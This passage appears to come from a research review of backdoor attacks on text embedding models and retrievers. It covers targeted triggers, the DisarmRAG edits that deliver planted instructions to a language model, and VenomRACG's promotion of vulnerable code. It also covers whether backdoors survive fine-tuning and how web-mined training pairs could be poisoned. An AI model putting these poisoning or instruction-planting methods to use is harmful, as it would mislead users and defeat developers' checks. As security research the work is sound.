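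The 10% poisoning rate was the lowest that worked well. The targeted attack was weaker at lower rates, and a 50% rate damaged both the attack and the model's normal performance. An attacker who runs the training can easily poison 10% of the data, but this would be much harder for someone who can only slip text into another team's data.

### What a shared target vector means for search

Suppose a search system uses a model with BadCSE's targeted backdoor for both queries and documents. Any query $q$ with the trigger gets a vector close to the target $v$, and so does any document $d$ with the trigger. The query and the document therefore meet at $v$, whatever either of them is about:

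$$F(q\oplus t)\approx v,\quad F(d\oplus t)\approx v\quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos\big(F(q\oplus t),F(d\oplus t)\big)\approx 1$$

If two texts each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with the target, their similarity to each other is at least $2c^2-1$. For $c=0.97$, this minimum is 0.88, but if the two vectors differ from the target in unrelated directions, their similarity is about $c^2$, or 0.94. In the Red Planet example, the right answer scored only 0.61. Score distributions vary between models, but a triggered document would probably rank above most ordinary ones.

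An attacker could use this by planting a document that contains the trigger. The document can be unrelated to the query, whereas planted documents normally have to resemble it. But the trigger may have to be inserted several times in a long document, as in the POR experiments. A common word makes a poor trigger here, because every existing document that contains it also moves towards $v$ and competes with the planted one. Some retrievers use separate encoders for queries and documents, in which case the attacker has to backdoor both.

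The attacker could also set $v$ to the vector of a document already in the collection. Triggered queries would then retrieve that document even though nobody has modified it.

Nobody appears to have measured how well a single target vector works in a real search collection. Chen, Xin and colleagues list information retrieval among the uses of their model but tested it only on sentence similarity and classification. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) has the closest measurement, but it used grammar errors in both queries and documents as the trigger and didn't set a target vector.

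Their retriever was DPR, an early and widely used design with separate encoders for questions and passages. They added grammar errors to both the question and the passage that answers it in 20% of the training pairs. Contrastive training on these pairs led the model to give texts with errors similar embeddings. To represent the attacker's documents, they added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in the collection. In the paper's example, the retriever returns the right passage for a well-written question about the height of the actor who plays Hagrid, but returns an advertisement for a skirt when the question contains errors.

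Across five question sets, between 8.79% and 52.22% of questions with errors retrieved at least one of the attacker's passages in the top five, compared with 0.3% to 1.5% of questions without errors. Five passages picked at random would include one of the attacker's about 0.24% of the time. Triggered queries therefore do retrieve triggered documents, but far less reliably than the calculation for a single vector suggests. This is expected because the training pairs still matched in topic, so training still rewarded the model for using topic. The main results also don't include a clean model's rate on questions with errors, so part of the effect may not come from the backdoor.

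The attack's success depended heavily on which negatives the victim used in training. On one question set, the top-five rate was 3.5% when the negatives were just the other passages in the batch, and 59.9% when they were all "hard" negatives, wrong passages that share words with the question. Long and colleagues explain that a batch contains other poisoned passages, and using these as negatives pushes texts with errors apart again. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text, so they don't have this effect. But with hard negatives alone, 14.5% of error-free questions also brought up the attacker's passages, which a user would have a fair chance of noticing.

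### Backdoors that leave the documents unchanged

In September 2026, Xu, Hua and Xiao tested retriever backdoors against a search agent, a language model that searches, reads the results and searches again until it has an answer. They changed only the retriever and left the agent and the document collection, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, unchanged. They used two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, with 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document.

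The attacker may want to hide useful evidence, keep showing the agent one chosen document, or make the agent search for longer. For the first two goals, the team trained on 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 triggered ones, a proportion close to BadCSE's 10%.

To hide evidence, they gave each triggered question a new "correct" passage, one that the original retriever had ranked near the bottom. Training with the usual contrastive loss then moved that passage up the ranking and pushed the useful ones down. The table shows the results for the trigger "author". F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

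| Questions | Retriever | Original model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA | E5 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 |

Adding any of the three triggers ("author", "how" or "##") lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Without a trigger, the backdoored models scored within 1.92 points of the originals, and the largest difference was an improvement. The agent still answered many triggered trivia questions correctly, probably in part because the language model could answer them without retrieval.

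Inserting "author" into an unrelated question makes it odd, and that alone might hurt the answer. The table doesn't rule this out, because the original retrievers were tested only on unmodified questions. A smaller experiment does, because it used 90 questions that already contained "author". On these, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the original ones. Anyone could trigger this backdoor by asking who the author of a book is.

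Yet it would hardly show in an ordinary benchmark score. Only 0.8% of TriviaQA questions contain "author", so a loss of 16 points on those questions, about as many as E5 lost, would lower the average over the whole set by 0.13 points.

For the second goal, the team chose the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral and trained the retriever to return it for every question containing "author". For 99.8% to 100% of these questions, the article was in the top three in every round of searching, even though the agent kept changing its queries. It ranked first in more than 99.7% of rounds. F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, and the agent searched for about one extra round on average.

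The agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci" when asked about the president's helicopter and again when asked about the tip of a shoelace. The cathedral article mentions Leonardo. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how text from an irrelevant document can end up in an answer. The experiment didn't include a relevant but slightly wrong document, which would be more dangerous.

This backdoor left more traces. The cathedral turned up on 1.8% to 2.7% of questions without an inserted trigger, but never with the original retrievers, so someone who read a few hundred search logs might notice it. It probably appeared because some of those questions already contained "author" or the agent used the word in its own queries. Clean performance also fell slightly more, by up to 2.4 points.

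The attack also persists across rounds partly because this agent sends the retriever the original question along with its new query every time, so a trigger in the question is always present. Many systems send only the rewritten query. In those systems, the trigger could disappear after the first round, and the attack would probably be less persistent.

For the third goal, the team trained a separate model to predict from a passage whether the agent was about to stop searching. They then taught the retriever to favour passages that kept it searching. At the strongest of three settings, the number of rounds rose by 78–88%, the text the agent had to process rose by 81–87%, and F1 fell by 24–29 points. The absolute increases in rounds and text were small. A HotpotQA question went from 2.2 rounds to 4.0 and from about 1,500 tokens to 2,700, and only 7 of 2,000 triggered searches exceeded the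 agent's context limit. The wrong answers seem a bigger problem than the extra computation.

Xu, Hua and Xiao also report that an attacker can make these backdoors harder for existing detectors to find while keeping most of the harmful effect.

### DisarmRAG: a small edit aimed at one question

Training on thousands of triggered examples changes a model broadly. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to change the model as little as possible. Its backdoor activates on one particular question rather than on a trigger word, and is meant to deliver a planted instruction to the language model.

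Planted false documents work much less well than earlier papers suggested. When the system prompt told the language model to check the retrieved text or use its own knowledge, the average success rate of existing attacks fell from 82.3% to 22.3%. An attacker could plant a second text that tells the model to trust the documents without checking them, but a normal retriever won't return that text because it is unrelated to the user's question.

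DisarmRAG edits the retriever so that it does. A small helper network, trained in advance, computes a change to a weight matrix $W$ in the form

$$\Delta W=UV^{\top}$$

where $U$ and $V$ are tall, thin matrices. This restricts the change severely. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries, but if $U$ and $V$ have one column each, just 1,536 numbers determine the whole change. The helper network learns from two losses. A contrastive loss pulls the question and the planted instruction together, and a second loss keeps the question itself from moving:

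$$\mathcal{L}_{reg}=(1-E_q^{orig}\cdot E_q^{edit})+(1-E_n^{orig}\cdot E_n^{edit})$$

$E_q^{orig}$ and $E_q^{edit}$ are the question's vectors before and after the edit, and $E_n$ is the vector of a similar question. The edit therefore has to work mainly by moving the planted instruction's vector toward the question's, whereas BadCSE moves the triggered query's vector away from its usual position. Because the question's vector stays nearly in place here, the question can still retrieve its normal documents along with the instruction.

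The team tested 100 questions from each of three datasets, editing the retriever separately for each question. With two versions of Contriever, the instruction reached the top five results for 96% to 100% of the questions. An attack succeeded if the language model gave the attacker's answer without also giving the right one. With GPT-4o mini and the Natural Questions dataset, the attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 48% for the best attack that only planted documents. The advantage was smaller elsewhere, such as 83% compared with 67% for one version of Contriever on HotpotQA. All six language models in the main tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently to such instructions.

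Normal search quality barely changed after one edit. On three datasets from BEIR, a public collection of retrieval tests, nearly every score for Contriever moved by less than 0.4 points. The exception was a fall of 1.13 points in the share of right documents among the top 100, so the paper's claim of a difference under 1% is slightly too strong. The claim also depends on the number of questions and on the model. After an edit for 25 questions, the scores fell by 1.4 to 5.2 points, and the attack's success rate with GPT-4o mini was 78% to 83%. GTE, a newer embedding model, lost 2.3 to 3.5 points. A developer who compared the scores of such a checkpoint with those of the original would see that the model had changed, but couldn't tell from the scores what the change was.

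Comparison with other methods suggests that the small edit matters. When Dai and colleagues retrained the whole retriever to link each question with both the instruction and the false documents, the attack succeeded 85% of the time, but normal search became much worse on all three datasets. They also re-ran TrojanRAG, a 2024 retriever backdoor that uses trigger words, and its best success rate was 65%.

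*Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) applies the same general idea to two popular models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3. It also promotes chosen passages for chosen prompts, and it groups the edits to reduce interference between them.

### Vulnerable code and common query words

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, from December 2025, describes VenomRACG, an attack on systems that retrieve code examples from a collection and give them to a language model as a guide. The attack exploits the fact that programmers may use generated code without reading every line.

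The backdoor links an ordinary word in the query with a strange name in the code. For example, the attacker might take all the training pairs whose description contains "file" and rename a variable in the matching code to "obos". After contrastive training, the model embeds queries containing "file" closer to any code that contains "obos". The team renamed the variable whose renaming changed the code's vector most. They reasoned that the code's meaning would then be less help, so the model would have to learn the link with the new name. In an ablation test, choosing the variable this way raised the share of queries with planted code in the top five from 16% to 50%.

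They fine-tuned CodeBERT, a base encoder for code, on about 412,000 pairs. They then added ten vulnerable pieces of code with the strange name to a collection of about 22,000, so these made up less than 0.05% of it. The three query words they tested, "given", "file" and "get", each occur in 6% to 8% of queries.

In the main tests, at least one of the ten pieces reached the top five for 37% to 51% of the queries with the chosen word. One of them ranked first for only 11% to 18%. Ranking quality on other queries didn't fall. The top-five rate in the paper's abstract, 51.29%, came from a test in which the attacker had never seen the collection and had used public code to guess its contents. The paper's introduction attributes this figure to an attacker who had seen the collection, but the results table lists it for one who hadn't. Overall, seeing the collection made no consistent difference.

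VenomRACG's effect on the finished code is harder to judge. GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code 17.6% of the time without an attack and 29% to 41% of the time under VenomRACG. For DeepSeek, the rates were 7.6% and 24% to 42%. DeepSeek's three- to fivefold increase is misleading, because it also wrote vulnerable code about 20% of the time under BadCode, an older attack that got planted code into the top ten results for at most 4% of queries. Planted code retrieved that rarely can't explain the rise from 7.6%, so the no-attack figure may cover a different mix of queries. BadCode is therefore the fairer baseline, and DeepSeek's rates under VenomRACG are 1.2 to 2 times as high. The judgments of which code was vulnerable also came from a language model, DeepSeek-R1, although the team reports that they agree well with human ones.

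### Whether the attacker also needs access to the documents

DisarmRAG, VenomRACG and the grammar-error attack all require the attacker to get text into the victim's collection. An attacker who can already plant documents may have little reason to backdoor the model as well.

Dai and colleagues' figures support the objection. One attack they use for comparison puts the expected question at the start of each planted passage, and an unmodified retriever returned these passages with retrieval scores of 89% to 100%. An attacker also doesn't need a backdoored model to make an attack selective. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes "test-time" backdoors, which leave the model's weights unchanged and use planted documents that are retrieved only when the query contains a trigger.

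With a backdoored retriever, this attacker can also deliver text that is unrelated to the question and still reads naturally. Without one, the attacker has to add strings of words that pull the text's vector towards the question. Dai and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with their planted instructions. Two of them got the instruction into the top five for only 34% and 15% of questions. The third always succeeded, but it produced gibberish that a simple filter would catch. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, was about 2,800, compared with 35 for normal text.

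Whether that advantage is worth the trouble depends on the collection. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* defends its assumption by pointing out that many systems collect code from GitHub and Stack Overflow, where anyone can post. An attacker can publish a model and some code and wait for somebody to use both. The objection is much stronger for a company that searches only its own manuals, because an outsider would have to get a model adopted and also get a document past the people who maintain the manuals.

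The objection does not apply to a different kind of harm, measured by Xu, Hua and Xiao. Their attacker never alters the collection, yet cuts the agent's F1 score on triggered questions by a third to a half. An attacker who plants nothing can hide documents or promote existing ones, but can't make the system repeat a falsehood that isn't already in the collection.

The attacker in these experiments knew what the collection contained, because it was Wikipedia and the training used passages from it. An attacker could also know the contents of published scientific papers or official software documentation, but couldn't choose a target document from a set of private manuals without having seen it. Hiding evidence might still work on private manuals. BadCSE's untargeted version needs no documents, because it only has to reverse the query's vector, and it worked on sentences from datasets that the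 team hadn't used for training. But nobody has shown this on a private document collection, and Xu, Hua and Xiao trained and tested their version on a single collection.

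## Tests of whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning

Papers on backdoors often report that an attack survives fine-tuning, but this can mean very different amounts of change to a model. An organization may use a downloaded checkpoint without further training. It may keep the model's weights fixed and train a small classifier on the vectors. It may fine-tune every weight on its own data, often with thousands of examples. Or a developer may build a new embedding model by training a backdoored base encoder contrastively on hundreds of millions of text pairs.

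A checkpoint used as downloaded needs no test of whether its backdoor survives fine-tuning, but the system around it can still differ from the attacker's, for example in how precisely it stores vectors. In one set of runs, Xu, Hua and Xiao stored the document vectors as 16-bit numbers, and the cathedral article still ranked in the top three for at least 99.9% of questions with the trigger.

### Frozen models with a new classifier

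BadCSE is a backdoor that reverses or redirects the vectors of triggered sentences, and the paper's abstract describes it as "resistant against downstream finetuning". To test this, Chen, Xin and colleagues froze the backdoored model and trained a logistic regression classifier (a weighted sum with a threshold) on its vectors for each of six tasks. Four of the tasks were about sentiment, one was telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and one was recognizing paraphrases.

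With the untargeted backdoor, the trigger made the classifiers worse than guessing. The supervised model classified 32.6% of triggered film reviews correctly, compared with 81.9% for a clean model on the same text, and 19.3% of triggered product reviews, compared with 88.9%. Averaged over the six tasks, the supervised model lost 72% of the clean model's accuracy and the unsupervised one lost 61%.

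Scores fall this far below 50% because the backdoor is designed to reverse the vector, which usually reverses the classifier's label, as with POR's paired triggers. A perfect reversal would lower an accuracy of 88.9% to about 11.1%, and the backdoor caused most of that drop.

The targeted backdoor gives triggered text the vector of a sentence praising a documentary. With the supervised model, triggered text got the attacker's intended label 92% to 100% of the time on five tasks, but only 57% on the subjective–objective task. The classifier for that task could not confidently label the documentary sentence as subjective or objective. An attacker who doesn't know the task can't choose a sentence that its classifier will label with high confidence. With other target sentences, success ranged from 57% to 100%.

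None of this tests whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, because the encoder's weights never change and a triggered sentence has the same vector before and after the classifier is trained. The experiment does show that a classifier trained by somebody else will usually classify that vector as the attacker wants. Chen, Xin and colleagues also found that, with a classifier attached, the last four of BERT's twelve layers attend strongly to the trigger "cf", and they took this as a sign of robustness. But a frozen encoder would show the same pattern without the classifier.

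Results for BadEncoder, a backdoor for image encoders, suggest how much the distinction can matter. In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) used a backdoored encoder to supply the features for a separate traffic-sign classifier, and the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time. Wang, Guo and colleagues planted the same type of backdoor in an encoder of the same design, then fine-tuned all its weights on the same traffic-sign dataset, and the attack succeeded 5.8% of the time. The two encoders had different training data, and the second team was presenting a rival attack, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

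Freezing the encoder is still a realistic way to use a model. When Wei and colleagues froze a RoBERTa encoder with the POR backdoor and trained only a small set of added parameters (prompt-tuning), the attack success rate stayed high however much data they used. Some embedding models also keep their encoder frozen. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026), the contrastive training can be limited to a small adapter that combines the encoder's token vectors into one. If the encoder were backdoored, this training would not change the token vectors it passes to the adapter. The standard version of POR changes only the classification token's vector, so its effect would depend on how much weight the adapter gives to that token.

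### The direct test on a retriever

Xu, Hua and Xiao ran the most direct test of full fine-tuning on a retriever. They took the E5 model whose backdoor hides useful evidence when a question contains "author", and trained all its weights on 27,500 clean text pairs. They evaluated the model every five epochs (passes through the data), up to 30, and rebuilt the index of the Wikipedia collection each time.

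They also tried a harsher treatment, magnitude pruning, because a backdoor might depend on weights that matter little for normal text. Before the same fine-tuning, they set the smallest 30% of the weights in the model's linear layers to zero and kept them there throughout. The table gives the search agent's F1 scores.

| Model | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, with trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, with trigger |
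|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
| After pruning and fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |

On HotpotQA, five epochs of clean fine-tuning restored the model's score without the trigger to that of the original model but did not improve its score with the trigger. An owner who tested the model only without the trigger would have seen it improve.

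For each treatment and dataset, the table shows the epoch with the highest triggered score, which is the best result for the defender. Clean fine-tuning therefore did not raise triggered F1 on HotpotQA above 25.46 at any of the six points measured. By the thirtieth epoch, the model had seen about 14 times as many examples as the attacker needed to plant the backdoor.

The team also adapted a defence called BPO, in which the defender plants a second backdoor and then trains the model to forget it, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear too. The model did forget the defender's backdoor. On 512 training pairs, the defender's target document won every time after planting and never after unlearning. But triggered F1 for the attacker's backdoor fell slightly, so forgetting one backdoor did not help with the other.

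This evidence has a large gap because the defender's clean pairs came from the same public dataset as the attacker's. Both used 27,500 pairs, so they may even be the same ones. A model that already fits its training data changes little when trained on it again. An organization that fine-tunes on its own support tickets or contracts would probably change the weights more, and in different directions. The test also covers only one retriever and one trigger.

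### More data and different data

Experiments on classifiers suggest that the number of different examples matters more than the number of epochs. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT encoder with the POR backdoor on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews, and counted how many times they had to insert a trigger to change the predicted label. Most triggers worked about as well as before until the set reached 128,000 reviews. At that size many had weakened, and the model had largely forgotten some of them, including "serendipity". At 512,000 the attack no longer worked. (Wei and colleagues cite this paper for a threshold of 32,000, but its own text puts the change at 128,000.)

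Training for up to 25 epochs did much less damage. Shen and colleagues explain that once the model has converged, repeating the same examples adds no new information.

The retriever result fits this pattern. The retriever was fine-tuned for thirty epochs, but on only 27,500 different pairs, well within the range where POR survived. Many organizations will fine-tune on datasets in that range too, since Shen and colleagues found that most classification datasets on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples.

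Wei and colleagues saw the same fading in RoBERTa, where the attack success rate fell gradually as they fine-tuned on more news articles. They also plotted the vectors after training on just 6,000 articles. Triggered texts were still close to the target vector when the model was frozen, but were already far from it with full fine-tuning. Such a drift can change which documents a search returns even if a classifier's label stays the same.

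Two studies of backdoored language models give some idea of how a change of domain might affect a backdoor's survival. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) used clean data from the same distribution as the data that planted the backdoor. After training on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on one set of agent tasks and 100% of the time on another. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted the backdoor with programming exercises, then fine-tuned the model on clean news classification data. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%, while accuracy on the news task was normal.

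This is to be expected if unfamiliar data does more damage, but the comparison is loose. The *Malice in Agentland* experiments poisoned a quarter to a half of the original training data, which may have made the backdoors unusually strong, and the trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the length of the input instead of a word. Even 40% would be a serious problem in a deployed search system.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how it was planted. Wang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned image encoders for 20 epochs and measured the attacks' success rates after each epoch. TransTroj's success rate on one set of object photographs fell from 99.7% to 98.7%. On a similar set, NeuBA's fell from 97.3% after two epochs to 46.3% after twelve. They argue that normal images of the target category help keep TransTroj's backdoor in place because its triggered images already resemble that category. Someone attacking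 a text model might get a similar effect by choosing a trigger word already related to the target document, but the backdoor's effect would then be less surprising and less useful.

### Distillation

Developers now often build embedding models by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of another (the teacher). For instance, the Persian retrieval model in *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) is a student with the architecture of Qwen3-Embedding. If the student is trained only on clean text, it might learn the teacher's normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

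Han and colleagues tested distillation on image encoders, using 5% of the clean pretraining images, or about 2,500. According to their abstract, it cut the attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51%. These two figures don't seem to measure the same thing, because the first matches an average over two attacks and the second matches the result for BadEncoder alone. BadEncoder's success rate fell from 99% to 28%, and that of the other attack, BASSL, fell from 62% to 9%.

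It is less clear that distillation caused the reduction. In this version, the teacher was a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored encoder, and the student started from the backdoored weights. Fine-tuning alone on the clean images, with no student, brought BadEncoder down to 22%. Students that started from random weights did a little better, at 17%.

Fine-tuning on about 2,500 pictures removed most of the backdoor in the image encoder, while fine-tuning on 27,500 text pairs removed none of the one in the retriever. The attacks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that fine-tuning changed the image encoder more. Its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 68.0%, whereas the retriever's normal scores changed by less than two points. Fine-tuning that changes a model little enough to preserve its normal performance may also leave the backdoor in place.

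For text, whether a backdoor survives distillation should depend on the trigger. A student trained from scratch can learn the teacher's response to a rare string only if that string appears in the distillation texts. A common word such as "author" will appear in them, so the student will learn to copy the teacher's misplaced vectors along with the normal ones. This is an inference from how distillation works, since the experiments by Han and colleagues cover only images.

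### Why a rare trigger might survive

The usual explanation for survival is that fine-tuning never touches a rare trigger. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) makes this argument about the vector that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts a weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed. For the stored vector $e_t$ of token $t$, the gradient is

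$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t}=\sum_{i\,:\,\text{token } i \,=\, t}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector that enters the first layer at position $i$. The sum runs over the places where the token occurs in the training texts. If it never occurs, there is nothing to add up and the gradient is zero.

One thing can still change the vector. Most fine-tuning uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With AdamW, the usual training algorithm, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01 multiply each weight by $1-0.0000002$ per step. After 10,000 steps, the factor is

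$$(1-2\times10^{-7})^{10000}\approx e^{-0.002}\approx 0.998$$

The vector has become about 0.2% shorter and still points in the same direction. The longest fine-tuning run by Xu, Hua and Xiao took about 3,200 steps, so decay at this setting would have had even less effect there.

The calculation is right for the stored token vectors, but POR's backdoor is in the layers above them. Chen, Xin and colleagues found the same for BadCSE. All texts pass through those layers, so every training step changes them whether or not the trigger is present.

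*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that standard fine-tuning mostly changes the top layers, so it proposes planting backdoors in lower ones. BadCSE may be more fragile than its paper suggests, since the strong attention to its trigger appears in the top four layers.

A layer can also change a lot and still treat the trigger the same way. Take a single linear layer with weights $W$, and let $h$ be the vector that reaches it from the trigger. One step of plain gradient descent on clean inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ changes the layer's output for the trigger by

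$$\Delta W\,h=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,(x_i\cdot h)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the gradient at the layer's output for input $i$. Each clean input affects the trigger in proportion to $x_i\cdot h$, the overlap between the two vectors. If $h$ is (0, 1) and all the clean inputs lie along (1, 0), the overlap is zero and the output for the trigger stays put. A clean input at (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.6 and will move it.

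Real models are more complex, but the formula suggests that a backdoor survives fine-tuning if clean text rarely produces internal vectors like the trigger's. Larger and more varied datasets are more likely to contain text that does, which would explain why backdoors fade as the amount of data grows.

It would also explain an odd result from Shen and colleagues, who planted common words as triggers and then fine-tuned on sentiment. The word "the" occurred about 40,000 times in the fine-tuning data, yet inserting it an average of 1.7 times still changed the label afterwards. "Great" took an average of 8.4 insertions and "bad" took 14.8. How often a trigger appears in the clean data seems to matter less than whether the task depends on that word.

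### Common triggers such as "author"

The gradient argument doesn't apply to a common trigger. Xu, Hua and Xiao fine-tuned with 256 questions per step. If 0.8% of those contained the word "author", as in TriviaQA, each step would include about two such questions on average, and 87% of steps would include at least one. Many of the passages would contain the word too.

The stored vector for "author" therefore gets a gradient at most steps, and clean pairs keep training the model to match questions about authors with the right passages. The backdoor still survived, perhaps because the attacker's training data already included enough of these clean questions for the model to learn to handle both them and the poisoned ones. If so, training on the clean questions again would change little, but new questions about authors from another source might do more.

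Training on corrected trigger examples seems to work much faster than clean fine-tuning. In an experiment on hiding the cathedral backdoor from detectors, Xu, Hua and Xiao trained the model for 20 steps on data that included questions with "author" inserted, each paired with its proper document. Triggered F1 on HotpotQA rose from 30.3 to 36.4, although the model still retrieved the cathedral article for 98.8% of the questions. The training also had other goals, so the corrected pairs may not account for the whole gain. Still, those 20 steps improved triggered answers more than 3,200 steps of clean fine-tuning did for the evidence-hiding backdoor. A defender would have to know the trigger to create such pairs deliberately.

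### Contrastive training from a backdoored base encoder

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a backdoor in a base encoder survives the large-scale contrastive training that turns the encoder into an embedding model. This is surprising, because a long contrastive phase on loosely matched text pairs is now routine, as *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) notes.

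The main reason to expect the backdoor to fade is the amount of training data. POR stopped working after fine-tuning on 512,000 reviews, and E5's contrastive training used more than 500 times that number of text pairs.

The contrastive loss also directly penalizes a backdoor that gives all triggered texts the same vector. Suppose $K$ queries in a batch contain the trigger and so share a vector, but each has a different correct passage. The model then assigns the same probabilities to the passages for each of these queries. The probabilities of the $K$ correct passages add up to at most 1, so the average loss on these queries is at least $\log K$.

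If "author" were as common in E5's training queries as in TriviaQA, a batch of 32,768 would include about 262 queries containing the word, and their average loss couldn't fall below 5.6. Training would then push strongly to separate them. A rare string seldom occurs twice in one batch, so queries containing it would mostly not be under this pressure. If one pair in a million contained the string, E5's training set would still include about 270 such pairs, and it is unclear whether these would be enough to remove the backdoor.

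There are also reasons to expect a backdoor to survive. E5's batches are so large that one pass through 270 million pairs takes only about 8,200 steps, less than three times as many as in the longest run by Xu, Hua and Xiao. It is also unclear how deeply contrastive training changes an encoder. According to *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), researchers still have a poor understanding of whether training a model for retrieval alters the knowledge it already holds or mostly makes use of it. If the lower layers stay largely unchanged, a backdoor in them might survive.

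The closest evidence comes from CLIP, a model that learns by contrastive training to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. *CleanCLIP* (2023) reports that further training on clean pictures and captions weakened several kinds of backdoor without harming normal performance. But besides using the ordinary contrastive loss, the method trains the model to match each picture, and each caption, with an altered copy of itself. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) finds that the method does not work well against triggers unlike those the alterations disrupt. These results come from cleaning a finished model with a small dataset, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen to BERT.

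A common-word trigger planted in a base encoder seems unlikely to survive training like E5's. A rare string is more likely to survive, especially if the attacker only wants to hide documents and doesn't need the vector to stay near a particular target.

An experiment could settle this fairly directly. Researchers would start with three copies of BERT: a clean one, one with POR planted in the average of the token vectors, and one with UOR-G. Each backdoored copy would have a rare string and a common word as triggers. The researchers would give all three copies the same contrastive training on the same public text pairs, saving each model after 100,000, 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and the full 270 million pairs.

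At each point they would run a standard set of search queries with and without the triggers, and count how often the right document drops out of the top ten. Running the same queries on the clean copy would show how much of any loss comes from the inserted word alone. They would also measure how similar each triggered query is to its normal version, to see whether the backdoor can still hide documents, and how similar it is to the attacker's target vector, to see whether the backdoor can still steer a search towards a chosen document.

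Two variations would help explain the result. Training for 270 epochs on one million pairs, instead of one epoch on 270 million, would separate the effect of new data from the effect of more steps. Removing every pair that contains a trigger would show how much the gradient argument explains. Each experiment would need several random seeds, since NeuBA's success varied a lot between fine-tuning runs.

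If each run takes as much processor time as training the mid-sized E5, one full run for each of the three encoders would take roughly 100 processor-days. Reaching the early checkpoints takes far less, and the runs may not need to continue if triggered queries already behave normally after a million pairs. Testing a finished retriever on a change of domain would take even less processor time. This would involve fine-tuning the backdoored E5 on 27,500 legal or medical text pairs, instead of the attacker's kind of data, and measuring triggered F1 again.

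## Poisoning the web-mined text pairs that train embedding models

An honest team can unknowingly train a backdoor into its own embedding model if an attacker has written some of the text pairs in the training data. The team then publishes the model under its real name with genuine benchmark scores, so checking who published it wouldn't protect users.

The attacker has to get text into the dataset, get it past the team's filters, and supply enough of it to change the model. Researchers have shown that getting text into web datasets is cheap. Nobody seems to have tested whether the filters would remove it, and most of the evidence on how many pairs an attacker needs comes from other kinds of model.

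### How developers mine text pairs

Developers can't write hundreds of millions of text pairs by hand, so they look for places where the web already puts two related texts together, such as a headline and the article below it. E5's dataset, called CCPairs, is a typical result. Wang and colleagues list its sources and the number of pairs left after filtering:

| Source | Query side | Passage side | Pairs (millions) |
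|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | title or abstract | the paper's abstract, or the title or abstract of a paper it cites | 90 |
| Common Crawl | page title | passage from the page | 69 |
| Reddit | post | comment | 60 |
| Wikipedia | article name and section title | passage from the section | 24 |
| Stack Exchange | question | answer | 19 |
| News | headline or highlight | passage from the article | 3 |
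| Other | various | various | 6 |

One of the Reddit pairs consists of a post with the question of what makes a good client and a comment with the answer that good clients respect schedules and pay on time.

The paper's figures are consistent with each other. The data sources add up to 271 million pairs, and the paper states a total of about 270 million. Training ran for 20,000 steps with 32,768 pairs per batch, or 655 million pairs in all. That is 2.4 passes through the dataset, which the paper gives as approximately 2.5.

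Scientific papers are the largest source of text pairs, but nearly two-thirds of the pairs come from ordinary web pages, Reddit, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, where anyone can publish.

An attacker could easily satisfy the rules that the team applied before the main filter. These rules removed Reddit comments longer than 4,096 characters or with a score below 1, and web page passages with high perplexity under a language model. Reddit gives each new comment a starting score of 1, so an attacker's comment passes unless somebody votes it down. Fluent text passes the rule for web pages.

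An attacker can often write both halves of a pair. The owner of a web page writes its title and its text, and one person can post on Reddit from one account and reply from another. An attacker can also use citations to promote a document that somebody else wrote. If they put a trigger in a paper's title and cite an existing paper, the two titles become a pair.

Later recipes use much the same sources. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) adds translated sentences and web pages in many languages. *Granite Embedding Models* (2025) describes IBM models whose mined data are mostly titles and bodies from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific papers. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (November 2026) still calls it standard to train on mined pairs first and labelled pairs afterwards.

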